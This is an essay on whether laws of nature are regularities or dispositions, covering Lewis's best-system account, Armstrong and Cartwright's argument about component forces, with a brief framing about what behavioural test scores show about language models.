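# Laws of nature as regularities or dispositions, and what the difference means for evaluating AI behaviour

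## What the dispute is about

Laws of nature are general truths of the kind scientists look for, such as Newton's law of gravitation, the ideal gas law and Mendel's laws of inheritance. Philosophers disagree about what such a law is. Some hold that it is a regularity, a pattern in what happens that has no exceptions. Others hold that it describes what things are disposed to do, and that a thing can have a disposition for years without showing it because the right conditions don't arise. Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science whose work is central to the debate, has argued since 1980 that the laws of physics are false if read as plain descriptions of what happens.

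Suppose that salt has dissolved in every glass of water in which anyone has tried it. The law that salt dissolves in water might be this pattern, or it might concern salt's solubility, which explains the pattern. The two readings have different implications when someone adds a spoonful of salt to brine that already holds all the salt it can, and the spoonful doesn't dissolve. If the law is the pattern, "salt dissolves in water" was false all along and needs more careful wording. If the law concerns solubility, the added salt is as soluble as ever, and the state of the brine has kept it from dissolving.

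The same question arises about a language model, a program that produces text in reply to written prompts. Suppose a model has refused every harmful request in a test. The finding might be only that it refused those requests, or it might be that some property of the model led to the refusals and would lead to more of them outside the test.

A test of this kind is a behavioural evaluation. The testers choose a finite set of situations, put the system into each one and record what it does. They often summarise the results as a score, such as the share of requests that the system refused. They may want to learn what the system can do or what it tends to do, but either way they examine its behaviour and not the computation inside it. Most people who read the score care about other situations, such as requests the public will type next month in a language that nobody tested.

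### What a law is expected to do

"All the coins in my pocket are silver" may well be true, but it would only happen to be true, and nobody would call it a law. The reason can't simply be that it concerns one pocket, whereas laws are about the whole universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* rules this out with two generalisations, that no sphere of gold measures a mile or more across and that no sphere of uranium does.

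Neither sentence mentions a place, and both are very probably true, but the second is arguably a law and the first is not. Uranium has a critical mass, beyond which a chain reaction sets in, and this guarantees that nobody will ever find a uranium sphere of that size. Nothing comparable prevents a gold sphere of that size from existing; there just isn't one. Since the two sentences differ in a single word, the difference between a law and an accident cannot lie in grammar, truth or scope.

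The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* gives a longer list of five conditions, which both sides accept in its version of the dispute. A law is a factual truth and not a truth of logic; it holds at every time and place; it contains no proper names; it is universal or statistical; and it has the form of a conditional, "if anything is an F, it is a G". (Even these conditions are open to question, because Galileo's law of free fall, which the Stanford entry offers as an apparent law, is about bodies on Earth.) The statement about the coins fails the test, because "my pocket" picks out a particular thing. But Karl Popper gave an example that meets all five conditions. The moa, a large flightless bird of New Zealand, is extinct, so some moa lived longer than any other. If that moa died at twelve, then "No moa lives beyond the age of twelve" is true for all time.

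The generalisation about moas still looks like an accident, as a story in the encyclopedia illustrates. Ludwig, the oldest moa, dies of an intestinal infection. Ten minutes earlier, a hunter had shot and killed his brother Johann, who was an hour younger and in perfect health. Had the hunter missed, Johann would have outlived Ludwig, and the generalisation would have been false.

That last sentence is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if things had gone differently. Philosophers expect a law to "support" counterfactuals. For example, the law that nothing with mass accelerates beyond the speed of light implies that a particle nobody ever pushed would have stayed below that speed however hard someone had pushed it. An accidental regularity doesn't support counterfactuals in this way. Even if every coin in my pocket is silver, a copper coin would not have turned to silver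 if I had put it there.

How much this proves depends on what "support" means, and *A Modest Proposal* distinguishes two senses. The first concerns belief. People who accept "all Fs are Gs" as a law will generally also accept that some other thing would have been a G if it had been an F. Someone who thinks laws are regularities can accept this, since it describes how people reason. The second sense concerns what there is in the world, and the two sides disagree about that.

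The two sides disagree about what "impossible" means. Imagine that intelligent life arose only on Earth and that a meteor wiped it out in 1900, three years before the Wright brothers flew. "No motorised aeroplane ever flies" would then have been true everywhere and always. People who believe in natural necessity say that the aeroplane would still have been possible, unlike a perpetual motion machine, and that the inventors merely ran out of time. They argue that a regularity theory cannot make this distinction. Regularity theorists reply, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that "physically impossible" never meant more than "inconsistent with a law", which on their theory means no more than "never happens at any time or place". This reply is consistent, but anyone who accepts it must give up a distinction that most people think they understand, between what never happens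 because of bad luck and what could not have happened at all.

A law should also explain its instances. If someone asks why the salt at the bottom of a glass has disappeared, we can answer that salt dissolves in water. Fred Dretske, a critic of regularity views, argued in 1977 that the mere fact that every F is a G cannot explain why this F is a G, because the fact to be explained is already part of the explanation. Deriving Q from "P and Q" fails to explain Q for the same reason. Regularity theorists reply that people have explained things for thousands of years without any notion of natural necessity, for example by saying that a casting cracked because it cooled too quickly.

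The dispute also concerns prediction. Nelson Goodman held that only a lawlike statement, one that would be a law if it were true, gains confirmation from its instances. In Dretske's example of a fair coin, the chance of ten heads in a row is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, before anyone tosses it. After nine heads, the chance that all ten will be heads has risen to 1/2. The nine tosses have in one sense strongly confirmed "all ten land heads", but only because nine of the ten opportunities for failure have passed. The chance of heads on the tenth toss is still 1/2. Goodman's defenders therefore say that the confirmation that matters is confirmation of unexamined cases, and that accidental generalisations do not receive it.

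A generalisation need not be a law to gain support from its instances. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagined asking fifty of the hundred men in a room whether they are third sons. If all fifty say yes, you would surely raise your expectation that the next man is one too, although no law of nature requires it. Presumably you begin to suspect that someone chose the guests for being third sons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that confirmation always depends on background beliefs, and that with suitable ones almost any generalisation, lawlike or not, can gain support from its instances. A run of successes supports a forecast when there is reason to think that something connects the observed cases with future ones. The two accounts of laws differ over what that connection could be.

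### A glass that nobody strikes

A drinking glass sits in a cupboard for forty years and is then melted down, without ever having been struck. At every moment it has a certain shape and position. These are occurrent properties, which are fully present at that moment and can be ascribed without mentioning anything that would happen. The glass is also fragile, which is a disposition, a property that consists in how the glass would behave under certain conditions. The blow that would break it is the stimulus condition, and the breaking is the manifestation. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, analyses the case in much the same way and adds the causal basis, by which she means the properties of the glass that would be causally responsible for its shattering.

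A glass that sits on a shelf for forty years without being struck never meets the stimulus condition for fragility and never shows the manifestation, which is shattering. It was still fragile, and the counterfactual "if someone had struck it, it would have shattered" was true of it. A tough plastic tumbler on the same shelf would have behaved in exactly the same way over those forty years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) observes that it seems no actual behaviour is ever necessary for an object to have the dispositions it has. Goodman found dispositions "ethereal" for this reason. Fragility seems to be a real similarity between glasses and china cups, yet that similarity may consist entirely in things that never happen.

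With a plain "if" in place of the counterfactual, an anvil that nobody strikes would count as fragile, because in elementary logic "if anyone strikes it, it shatters" is true of anything that nobody strikes. In the 1930s Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a scientific language built on observation, proposed a rule that avoids this absurdity: if someone puts a thing into water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The rule doesn't settle whether salt that stays dry is soluble. Carnap accepted this limitation, but many other philosophers did not, and the discussion moved on to counterfactuals, which cover untested things as well as tested ones.

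The line between occurrent and dispositional properties is less clear than the example of the glass suggests. D. H. Mellor argued in 1974 that even a triangle's shape implies a conditional: if someone correctly counted the corners, the answer would be three. Triangularity may therefore be a disposition too. Elizabeth Prior replied that the argument depends on what "correctly" means. If it describes the method of counting, the conditional can fail, since a sound method might yield five in a world with odd enough laws. If it describes the result, the conditional is circular. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* presents the exchange as unresolved. Some philosophers have concluded that every intrinsic property is both dispositional and "categorical", the term writers on the topic use for roughly what is here called occurrent.

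Philosophers who rely on occurrent properties disagree about which properties are occurrent. Cartwright and Merlussi (2016), in *Are laws of nature consistent with contingency?*, note that the word means different things to different "Humeans", the usual name for philosophers who want a world without built-in necessities. (Recent scholarship suggests that David Hume himself was not one of them.) Humeans do agree that the basic facts include no causing, necessitating or making things happen. In *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, Cartwright says that her objections to regularity views hold whichever list of approved properties one starts from. Clear cases are enough to state the dispute, such as shape, which is occurrent, and fragility, which is a disposition.

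### The two accounts

On the regularity account, laws are, or summarise, patterns in what actually happens. Nothing further makes the patterns hold.

On the dispositional account, things behave as they do because they have stable dispositions. These dispositions are also why laws hold, to the extent that they do.

Each camp contains several views. Few regularity theorists would count every true generalisation as a law, and David Lewis's best system account counts only those that belong to the best overall summary of the world. Among philosophers who favour dispositions, according to the PhilPapers summary of the topic, some think dispositions replace laws altogether, while others keep laws and ground them in dispositions. Cartwright's version, which treats what she calls capacities as basic, may belong with the first group. Other philosophers accept neither account. David Armstrong, for example,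 took a law to be a relation of necessitation between universals, which are properties that many things can share.

A regularity theorist has difficulty accounting for the fragility of a glass that is never struck, because the account has to rest on what other things did, such as the glasses that did break. A dispositional theorist can say that the fragility was in the glass all along, but has difficulty explaining what it is beyond the breaking and how anyone could know of it without striking the glass. Bird, in *The Dispositionalist Conception of Laws*, claims that the problems of rival views can be avoided by treating properties as dispositional by nature, as when charge is by nature a power to repel like charges. Lange (2004), in *A Note on Scientific Essentialism, Laws of Nature, and Counterfactual Conditionals*, denies that this view avoids the problems concerning counterfactuals. He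 argues that its defenders can explain how laws support counterfactuals only with devices as ad hoc as those they criticize in regularity theories.

The dispute is only partly about whether laws of nature have exceptions, though Cartwright's best-known argument is that the laws of physics do. Kistler (2020), in *Laws, Exceptions and Dispositions*, starts from the puzzle of whether laws can be universal regularities and still have exceptions. Cartwright and Merlussi distinguish two questions that readers tend to conflate. The first, which they call reliability, is whether what ought to happen according to the laws always does. The second, potency, is whether it happens because of the laws or merely in accord with them.

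Whether a pattern has exceptions is a separate question from whether anything explains it. In a world where nobody ever dropped salt into saturated brine and every grain that entered water dissolved, both sides would agree that the pattern had no exceptions. They would still disagree about whether explanation stops at the pattern or the pattern holds because of what salt is like. A regularity account also does not require a perfectly orderly world. Cartwright and Merlussi point out that if events are irregular enough, the best summary of them may consist of laws that give only probabilities, or that only limit what can happen to a range of outcomes.

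## Laws as regularities

On the simplest regularity account, it is a law that all Fs are Gs if and only if every F, at every time and place, is a G, where "F" and "G" are general descriptions that mention no particular thing. The spheres of gold and uranium are a counterexample, because both generalisations fit the definition but only the one about uranium looks like a law.

The simple theory also has trouble with vacuous generalisations, which are true because nothing fits their first half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "all plaid pandas weigh 5 lbs". There are no plaid pandas, so this is true, and so is "all plaid pandas weigh 6 lbs". The theory counts both as laws. Requiring a law to have at least one instance would exclude them, but it would also exclude Newton's first law, which concerns bodies on which no force acts, because there are no such bodies. A regularity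 theorist therefore needs some way other than counting instances to admit Newton's law and exclude the generalisations about pandas.

### Lewis's competition

David Lewis's solution was to judge generalisations together rather than one at a time. The idea goes back to John Stuart Mill, who asked in 1843 for the fewest and simplest assumptions from which the whole order of nature would follow. Frank Ramsey took up the idea in the 1920s.

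Lewis describes the world as a vast mosaic of particular facts, "just one little thing and then another" (quoted in Loewer 1996, *Humean Supervenience*). This Humean mosaic consists of points of space and time at various distances from each other, and of qualities at those points that need nothing bigger than a point to be present. *The Best Predictive System Account of Laws of Nature* (Dorst 2018) gives the example of a charm quark with a certain spin occupying a certain point. The qualities must be occurrent, and no fact in the mosaic makes any other fact the way it is. Laws are not additional facts in the mosaic, and any two worlds with the same mosaic have the same laws, a thesis Lewis called Humean supervenience.

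Hildebrand (2020), in *Non-Humean Theories of Natural Necessity*, compares the mosaic to a deck of cards. Suppose the cards lie in order of suit. A Humean takes the sequence as basic and treats "arranged by suit" as a convenient description of it. Most people who found such a deck would suspect that someone had arranged it, and Humeans' opponents similarly suspect that something is responsible for the order in nature.

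The next step is to consider all the true descriptions of the mosaic, each organised as a deductive system, which is a set of axioms and everything that follows from them. Some systems are stronger, meaning they give more information about the mosaic, and some are simpler. A system that lists every fact about every point is as strong as possible but far too long to be simple. Dorst's example of the opposite extreme is the system whose only axiom is "stuff happens". The best system strikes the best balance between strength and simplicity, and the laws are the generalisations that belong to it, as axioms or theorems. Its axioms might also include a few particular facts, perhaps about the Big Bang, but Lewis did not count these as laws.

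Nobody has to compare the systems for one of them to be the best. Sider points out in *Accept no substitutes* that systems are abstract objects, which have their degrees of strength and simplicity whether or not anyone considers them.

*Dynamic Humeanism* (Hicks 2016) defines one system as stronger than another if it rules out more possible worlds, and simpler if its sentences are shorter. Both definitions have problems. Any two systems of interest rule out infinitely many worlds, so we can compare their strength only if one rules out every world the other does and more, or if we have a way to weight the worlds.

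Length is an unreliable measure of a system's simplicity because it depends on vocabulary. For any system S, however long, we can invent a predicate "F" that applies to all and only the things in worlds where S is true. "Everything is F" then has exactly the content of S in three words. If such predicates were allowed, the system that states every truth would also be one of the simplest, and every true generalisation would be a law. Lewis therefore let the axioms mention only perfectly natural properties, the ones that mark real similarities between things. On his view, physics discovers these properties, which probably include mass and charge, together with the laws. Some Humeans find this hard to accept because it implies that the world has a structure nobody can observe directly.

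The best-system account classifies the earlier cases correctly. Quantum theory is plausibly part of the best system, and together with some truths about uranium it entails that no uranium sphere is a mile wide. The generalisation about gold follows from nothing else in the system, so it would have to be included as a separate axiom, which would complicate the system and add almost no information. Newton's first law would have belonged to the best system as part of a powerful theory, if that theory had been true. No theory uses the weight of plaid pandas.

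### A world of twelve flashes

To see how the competition works, suppose that the entire history of a world consists of twelve flashes, one after another, some followed by a click. Eight flashes are red and four are green. A click follows every red flash except flash 7, and none of the green ones. Flash 7 itself differs from the other red flashes only in its position in the sequence.

Each flash had four possible outcomes, so there are 4¹² (16,777,216) possible histories. In a world this small, we can measure a description's strength by counting the histories it allows, with fewer histories meaning a stronger description.

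| Description | True? | Length | Histories it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the click or silence at each flash | Yes | 12 entries | 1 |
| A click follows every red flash and no green flash | No | 2 rules | 4,096 |
| A click follows every red flash except flash 7, and no green flash | Yes | 2 rules and an exception | 6,144 |
| No click follows a green flash | Yes | 1 rule | 531,441 |

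(The rule with its exception leaves two possibilities at each of eleven flashes and three at flash 7, which gives 2¹¹ × 3 histories.) The full list is complete but summarises nothing. The rule about green flashes is short and true but leaves the red ones entirely open. Adding the rule about red flashes, with its exception, takes one sentence and a clause, and cuts the number of open histories by a factor of more than eighty. The same clause would be enough if there were a million flashes and only the seventh broke the rule, so the case for this description would be even stronger in a larger world.

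Lewis required every sentence in the best system to be true, which rules out the short rule without the exception. That rule is simpler and seems stronger, since it allows only 4,096 histories, but the actual history is not one of them. Laws therefore have no exceptions, because if "all Fs are Gs" is in the system, then every F is a G. As Lewis put it, "whatever else a law may be, it is at least an exceptionless regularity".

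He also remarked that a law with a clause permitting one exception might still be simple and strong enough to remain a law. Schrenk (2014), in *Better Best Systems and the Issue of CP-Laws*, builds on this remark by considering laws that hold everywhere except in some tiny region that is otherwise like regions where they do hold. In symbols, such a law is ∀u (Fu ∧ ¬@(x₀, y₀, z₀, t₀)u ⊃ Gu), or in words, "anything that is an F and is not at this place and time is a G". The law as written has no exceptions, because it excludes the place and time where the regularity fails.

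The best system might instead contain a law of chance, such as "a click follows a red flash with probability 7/8". Schrenk notes that a probabilistic law is simpler, because it needn't list the exceptions, but that a law that includes the exception is stronger. For such cases Lewis added a third virtue, fit, which is how probable a system makes the actual course of events. Given the colours of the flashes, the law of chance makes the actual run of clicks and silences only about 5 per cent likely ((7/8)⁷ × 1/8). Which version belongs in the best system depends on how well each combines with the rest of the system.

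### Laws that are slightly false

Wheeler (2017), in *Humeanism and Exceptions in the Fundamental Laws of Physics*, thinks writing exceptions into a law helps only when there are very few. Galileo's law of the pendulum gives the time of a swing from the pendulum's length and the strength of gravity alone. Every real pendulum departs from it a little because of friction at the pivot, air resistance and slack in the cord, so writing in the exceptions would mean naming every pendulum there has ever been. The same method would rescue any false generalisation, so it couldn't separate laws from accidental regularities.

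In "Lossy Laws" (2001), David Braddon-Mitchell made the more radical proposal that laws need not be true. He compared the best system to a compressed computer file, in a passage Wheeler quotes. Lossless compression shortens a file so that the original can be recovered exactly, and people use it for text, where a few wrong letters can ruin the sense. Lossy compression gives up some detail to make the file much smaller, as JPEG does with photographs. Braddon-Mitchell suggested that the best system might likewise give up some accuracy if it gained enough simplicity and strength. "A click follows every red flash" would then be a law of the twelve-flash world, and flash 7 would be a real exception to it.

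A Humean can accept this without bringing in powers or necessities, because an inaccurate summary is still only a summary. So someone who believes laws are regularities need not believe they are exceptionless. But the proposal doesn't specify how much inaccuracy a simpler rule can justify. One error in twelve may be acceptable for a shorter rule, or it may not, and nothing in the mosaic determines which. A law that isn't true is also odd, since "it is a law that red flashes produce clicks" would normally commit a speaker to the claim that they do.

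Wheeler takes the comparison further and identifies laws with the rules of the shortest possible description of all the data in the universe. His example is a string of digits that begins 0110100110010110. It looks random, but anyone can generate it by starting from 0 and repeatedly replacing each 0 with 01 and each 1 with 10. The two rules correspond to the laws, and the initial 0 to a particular fact. On this view a law is an instruction, so one can judge it by how well it compresses the data without asking whether it is true. That makes the pendulum easier to handle. It may also give Humeans a reply to Cartwright, who argues that even the fundamental laws of physics are false as descriptions of what bodies do.

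### Whose standards?

Another objection is that simplicity and balance are matters of human taste. If creatures with other minds would judge these differently, the laws of nature seem to depend on us. Lewis hoped that one system would be far better than its rivals by any reasonable standard, but no one has shown that this is so.

Lewis also claimed to have taken his standards from science, but Hicks denies that scientists trade strength for simplicity at all. They preferred Newton's theory of gravity to Kepler's three laws because it was more informative and more accurate, and they replaced Newton's theory with general relativity although it was considerably more complicated. They considered simplicity only when theories were otherwise equal. John Roberts and James Woodward had already made the same objection. Linnemann and Michels (2025), in *Laws of Nature as Results of a Trade-Off*, find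 concrete support for it in an example from automated scientific discovery, which suggests that theories are selected by a threshold on one virtue.

Hicks also raises a problem from Ned Hall, that Lewis's formula may count too many facts as laws. Suppose that a single number can code the position and momentum of every particle at some moment. Add that number to Newton's laws of motion and the whole history of the world follows, since those laws fix both past and future from the state at one time. This one extra axiom makes the system much stronger, but the system is then compatible with only one history. Physicists treat such a number as an initial condition, a fact about how things happened to start. Hicks concludes that Lewis left out what laws are for. Creatures who see only a small part of the world have to be able to discover the laws, and a complete inventory of particles is no use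 to such creatures.

Dorst makes a similar change to the account. On his version, the laws are the principles that best help creatures like us to predict, and they systematise the behaviour of macroscopic things, not of quarks. He thinks this also explains why people hold the laws fixed when they reason about what would have happened if things had been different. We ask whether we would have got our evidence if a certain hypothesis had been true, and we need the same principles to answer that as we use for prediction.

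Schrenk, like Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender, drops Lewis's natural properties and runs a separate competition for each science, such as chemistry or biology, in that science's own vocabulary. The laws then depend on the vocabulary. Schrenk accepts this, but adds that once we have chosen the vocabulary, nature alone determines which patterns it picks out. According to Hildebrand, other philosophers keep the competition but allow the mosaic to contain powers, which gives up the Humean part of the theory.

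### Can a summary explain what it summarises?

Suppose flash 3 was red and a click followed it. We can explain the click by citing the law that clicks follow red flashes, except for flash 7. But on Lewis's account, this is a law because it belongs to the best summary of the twelve flashes, including flash 3. So the click seems to help explain the law that is supposed to explain it. This circularity objection is related to Dretske's complaint that "every F is a G" cannot explain why this F is a G. In *Humeanism about Laws of Nature*, Bhogal, who describes himself as a committed Humean, calls the circularity objection perhaps the most common one to the view in recent years.

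Barry Loewer replied in 2012 that the charge of circularity depends on confusing two kinds of explanation. The mosaic explains the laws metaphysically, because it is what they consist in, while the laws explain events scientifically, as when a physicist cites them to account for the motion of a billiard ball. If these are different relations, the laws can explain events without any event explaining itself.

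Marc Lange answered that ordinary science links the two kinds of explanation. The distribution of an object's mass metaphysically explains where its centre of mass is, and that location scientifically explains why the object tipped over. So the distribution of mass helps to explain the tipping scientifically. If explanations always link in this way, the click at flash 3 helps to explain itself scientifically after all.

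Elizabeth Miller and others deny that whenever one thing helps to explain a second, and the second helps to explain a third, the first also helps to explain the third. In Miller's example, the energy of one air particle is part of what makes up the temperature of a room, and the temperature helps to explain why a drop of condensation ran down a glass at a certain speed. But that particle's energy made no difference to the drop and does not help to explain its speed. Lange disputes such cases. Even if Miller is right about them, some explanations do combine in this way, and Humeans need a reason why theirs don't.

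Bhogal appeals to the idea that scientific explanation unifies. To explain an event is to show how it fits into a wider pattern, and a metaphysical explanation can be chained to a scientific one only if it adds to the unity. Learning that flash 3 is part of what makes the law a law doesn't connect the flash with anything new. I think this answers the charge of circularity, provided that fitting an event into a pattern really does explain it. Bhogal admits that the unification theory of explanation remains sketchy. Even a fully developed theory would not satisfy a critic who wants to know what made the click happen, because on the Humean view nothing at the basic level makes anything happen.

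### Order by luck

Galen Strawson imagined a computer screen of 800 by 400 points on which a truly random device sets the colour of every point ten times a second. By chance, the screen shows what looks like a film of a woman walking into a house and putting a kettle on. He thought the Humean world was like this. If no tile of the mosaic constrains any other, the mosaic's order is an astonishing coincidence, and we have no reason to expect it to continue.

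The twelve flashes have 16,777,216 possible histories, and only one in 4,096 of these has a click after every red flash and none after a green one. Suppose we lived in such a history, gave every possible history the same weight, and waited for a thirteenth flash. That flash could go four ways, two of which fit the pattern, so the chance that the pattern continues is 1/2, the same as if we had seen no flashes.

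Bhogal points out that people who believe in governing laws, which make events conform to them, face the same trouble as Humeans if those laws can be as complicated as you like. A law might require clicks after red flashes up to flash 12 and after green ones from then on. If the law can require either arrangement at each flash, there are 4,096 possible laws for twelve flashes, and only one requires clicks after red throughout. Among the laws that fit the first twelve flashes, half require the pattern to break at the thirteenth. A believer in governing laws can refuse to take the complicated ones seriously, and some versions of the view may justify that refusal. But then a Humean can ask why orderly mosaics shouldn't get more weight in advance too.

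Helen Beebee argued in 2011 that induction is a problem for everybody, and the counting argument supports her. But it doesn't answer the objection that Humeans leave the regularity a coincidence. A governing law, if there is one, explains why the flashes behave alike, whereas a Humean law only records that they do. Bhogal thinks Humeans' most promising reply is that explanation can properly stop at the broadest patterns, since there is no wider pattern for them to fit into. He concedes that this reply needs a general account of which facts require explanation, and that the objection looks fatal if Humeans can't answer it.

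Humeans accept these difficulties partly because we observe only events, never necessities, and the same events are compatible with many different governing laws or with none. Tim Maudlin objects that this argument would also count against believing in electrons, which nobody has directly observed either. Humeans can reply that we need electrons to explain what we see, but their opponents say the same of governing laws.

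In some cases, the mosaic also seems to contain too little to settle what the laws are. Michael Tooley imagined a world with ten kinds of fundamental particle, and so fifty-five kinds of encounter between two particles. Physicists there have found laws for fifty-four. The other kind of encounter would be between particles of kinds X and Y, which never meet. It seems that there could still be a law about what would happen if they did, and that different laws would be compatible with the same mosaic. Beebee replies that such examples persuade only people who already think of laws as governing. That seems fair, but a Humean who gives this reply must still say that there may be no fact about what X and Y particles would do if they met.

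Armstrong, like Tooley and Dretske in the late 1970s, held that a law is a relation between universals, not a pattern or a summary of patterns. He wrote the law that Fs are Gs as N(F,G), which means that being F necessitates being G. The relation is contingent, but where it holds, every F is a G. Being uranium may thus necessitate being less than a mile across while being gold does not, and this doesn't depend on human standards of simplicity. Bas van Fraassen asked what this relation is, and why its holding between two universals should guarantee anything about particular things. Lewis objected that calling the relation "necessitation" doesn't show that it can necessitate anything, just as one can't have mighty biceps "just by being called 'Armstrong'". Armstrong answered in 1993 that N is causation, holding between types of thing instead of particular events. This identifies the relation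 but leaves unclear how it can hold both between types and between events.

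## Cartwright's argument that fundamental laws do not state the facts

Lewis and Armstrong disagree about what makes a generalisation a law, but both expect a law to be true of everything it covers. Cartwright argues in *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?* (1980) that the fundamental laws of physics do not meet this expectation. She reprinted the essay, with an added reply to a critic, in her book *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983).

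Cartwright argues against what she calls the facticity view, on which laws of nature describe facts about what real things do. Many generalisations fit this view well enough. A textbook she quotes reports that American knife fish hide by day under river banks or among roots and come out only at night, which describes how the fish, or most of them, behave. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had denied that biology has genuine laws, because its generalisations have exceptions. Cartwright answers that by this standard physics is worse off, since its fundamental laws are not true even for the most part. Unlike the usual sceptic about things nobody can see, she believes in electrons, and doubts only that the fundamental laws describe what they do.

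### Two charged spheres

Her main example is Newton's law of gravitation, according to which two bodies with masses m and m′ at a distance r attract each other with a force F = Gmm′/r², where G is a constant. Bodies can also have electric charge. Charges of the same sign repel, and Coulomb's law gives the force between charges q and q′ as F = kqq′/r², where k is another constant. Cartwright gives no figures, but a calculation illustrates the problem.

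Take two spheres of 1 kg each, with their centres one metre apart and nothing else nearby. If neither has any charge, they attract each other with about 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ newtons. Now give each sphere a charge of about 8.6 × 10⁻¹¹ coulombs, which takes some 540 million surplus electrons. The electric repulsion is then also 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ newtons, and the spheres stay where they are. Finally, double both charges. The force depends on the product of the charges, so the repulsion becomes four times as large, and the spheres move apart. (They do so very slowly. Starting from rest, each would take nearly three hours to move a centimetre.)

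| Charge on each sphere | Force from the law of gravitation | Force from Coulomb's law | Resultant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ N, attraction | None | 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ N, attraction |
| 8.6 × 10⁻¹¹ C | 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ N, attraction | 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ N, repulsion | Zero |
| 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ C | 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ N, attraction | 2.67 × 10⁻¹⁰ N, repulsion | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ N, repulsion |

Coulomb's law and the law of gravitation both divide by r², so bodies whose electrical repulsion cancels gravity at one distance will be in balance at any other, as Rowbottom points out in *On Component Forces in Physics*.

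The law of gravitation correctly gives the force between the uncharged spheres. For the balanced spheres, it gives an attraction of 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ newtons, although the total force on each is zero. For the spheres with doubled charges, it gives the same attraction, but they repel each other with three times that force. The imbalance is far greater in an atom, where the electric force between a proton and an electron is more than 10³⁹ times as strong as the gravitational force.

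So if the law of gravitation is about the total force between two bodies, it is true of the first pair of spheres and false of the other two. If it is about what gravity contributes to the total, it is true of all three pairs, provided there really is such a contribution. Much of the dispute over Cartwright's essay is about whether there is.

### The argument in steps

Cartwright doesn't number her premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

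1. If the law of gravitation describes what bodies do, it is true only if any two bodies exert a force of Gmm′/r² on each other.
2. When two bodies have charge as well as mass, only one force occurs between them, the resultant, and its size is not Gmm′/r².
3. So, as a description of what bodies do, the law is false of charged bodies.
4. If we restrict the law to bodies under no other force, it is true, but it no longer applies to charged bodies.
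5. Physicists use the law to explain what charged bodies do, and for this purpose it must give the same force in combination with other laws as it gives alone.
6. So the version of the law that is true cannot explain the behaviour of charged bodies, and the version that explains it is false.

Most people would first reply, as in the fourth step, that the law always had an unspoken condition, "if no forces other than gravity are at work". Cartwright accepts that the law with this condition is true, or at least that physicists hold it true within the theory. But the restricted law covers only the uncharged spheres. It does not explain why the second pair stays still or why the third pair separates, because gravity is not the only force acting on them.

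The fifth step rests on how physicists explain such cases. To account for the net repulsion of 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ newtons, they calculate a repulsion of 2.67 × 10⁻¹⁰ newtons from Coulomb's law and subtract 0.67 × 10⁻¹⁰ newtons, the force that gravity would exert if it acted alone according to the law of gravitation. John Stuart Mill called this the composition of causes, and it works only if each law keeps the same form whether or not other causes are present. On Cartwright's view, though, no force of 0.67 × 10⁻¹⁰ newtons occurs between the charged spheres. She concludes that "there is a trade-off here between truth and explanatory power".

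Cartwright argues that fundamental laws fail to state the facts because of the nature of explanation, not because of anything peculiar to physics. She allows that some laws of physics do state facts and that some explanatory laws in biology do not.

### Are the component forces real?

Cartwright rejects the obvious reply, which is that both forces are present and combine by vector addition. Vector addition takes account of the forces' directions as well as their sizes, and for two forces along the same line it is ordinary addition or subtraction. On this account, the law of gravitation truly describes one force, Coulomb's law truly describes the other, and the resultant is their sum. Cartwright calls this a nice story but only a metaphor. In her view, people add the numbers that represent forces, but no addition takes place in nature, and the only force that occurs is the resultant.

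Mill thought the separate effects were real because they were parts of the total effect. If one force drives a body north and another drives it east, the body travels as far in each direction as each force alone would have carried it. Cartwright objects that a body always heading north-east never travels due north, so no northward motion can be part of its journey. A body pulled equally hard to the left and to the right doesn't move, yet Mill would have to say that it has moved several feet both ways. She concedes that intuitions about these cases differ.

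Her objection has several weaknesses. Wilson (2009), in *The Causal Argument Against Component Forces*, agrees with Cartwright that component forces don't exist when several causes act together, but notes that her example is about motions, which are effects of forces. The forces might have northward and eastward parts even if the motions don't. Spurrett (2001), in *Cartwright on laws and composition*, finds that the book by Judith Jarvis Thomson that Cartwright cites in support is mostly about the temporal parts of events, and that Thomson never argues in it that events lack spatial parts.

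A sum also need not contain the things that went into it. Bertrand Russell had argued in 1903, much as Cartwright does, that component forces are not parts of the resultant, and Ernest Nagel replied that this assumes too narrow an idea of a sum. Spurrett compares demanding literal parts to expecting a bank withdrawal to consist of the same notes and coins that were paid in. Wilson sides with Russell about parts. In the third pair of spheres, the repulsion of 2.67 × 10⁻¹⁰ newtons is larger than the resultant, so it cannot be a part of it. But component forces might exist without being parts of the resultant.

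Lewis Creary proposed in 1981 that the component forces are real and the resultant is the fiction. He distinguished laws of causal influence, such as the law of gravitation and Coulomb's law, which give the forces that bodies exert, from laws of causal action, such as Newton's second law, which give the combined effect of those forces. As Creary reads the second law, the forces on a body jointly produce the acceleration that a single force equal to their vector sum would have produced. Each of the balanced spheres is then under two real forces, and their sum of zero is only a calculated quantity.

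In 1983 Cartwright accepted much of this. She wrote that Creary "may well be right about resultant and component forces", but argued that his scheme would not work outside mechanics because other sciences seldom have a general law of action. Fick's law of 1855, for example, gives the rate at which a substance diffuses from the differences in its concentration. It holds only when nothing else drives the flow. Temperature differences within the liquid also drive a flow, which physicists call the Soret effect. They can correct Fick's law for this combination, but the correction doesn't tell them how to handle the next one. Lars Onsager developed a general method for such cases from 1931 on, but Cartwright cites Clifford Truesdell, a specialist in mechanics, who judged its principles vacuous because people have to apply them differently in each new situation.

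Spurrett thinks this is irrelevant, because a law of influence can be true even if nobody knows how the influences combine. He is right about truth, and Cartwright nearly concedes this when she grants that on Creary's scheme the basic laws may give true accounts of the influences. Her remaining complaint is that such laws provide little of what anyone wants to know about a flow, most of which comes from a collection of special-purpose rules.

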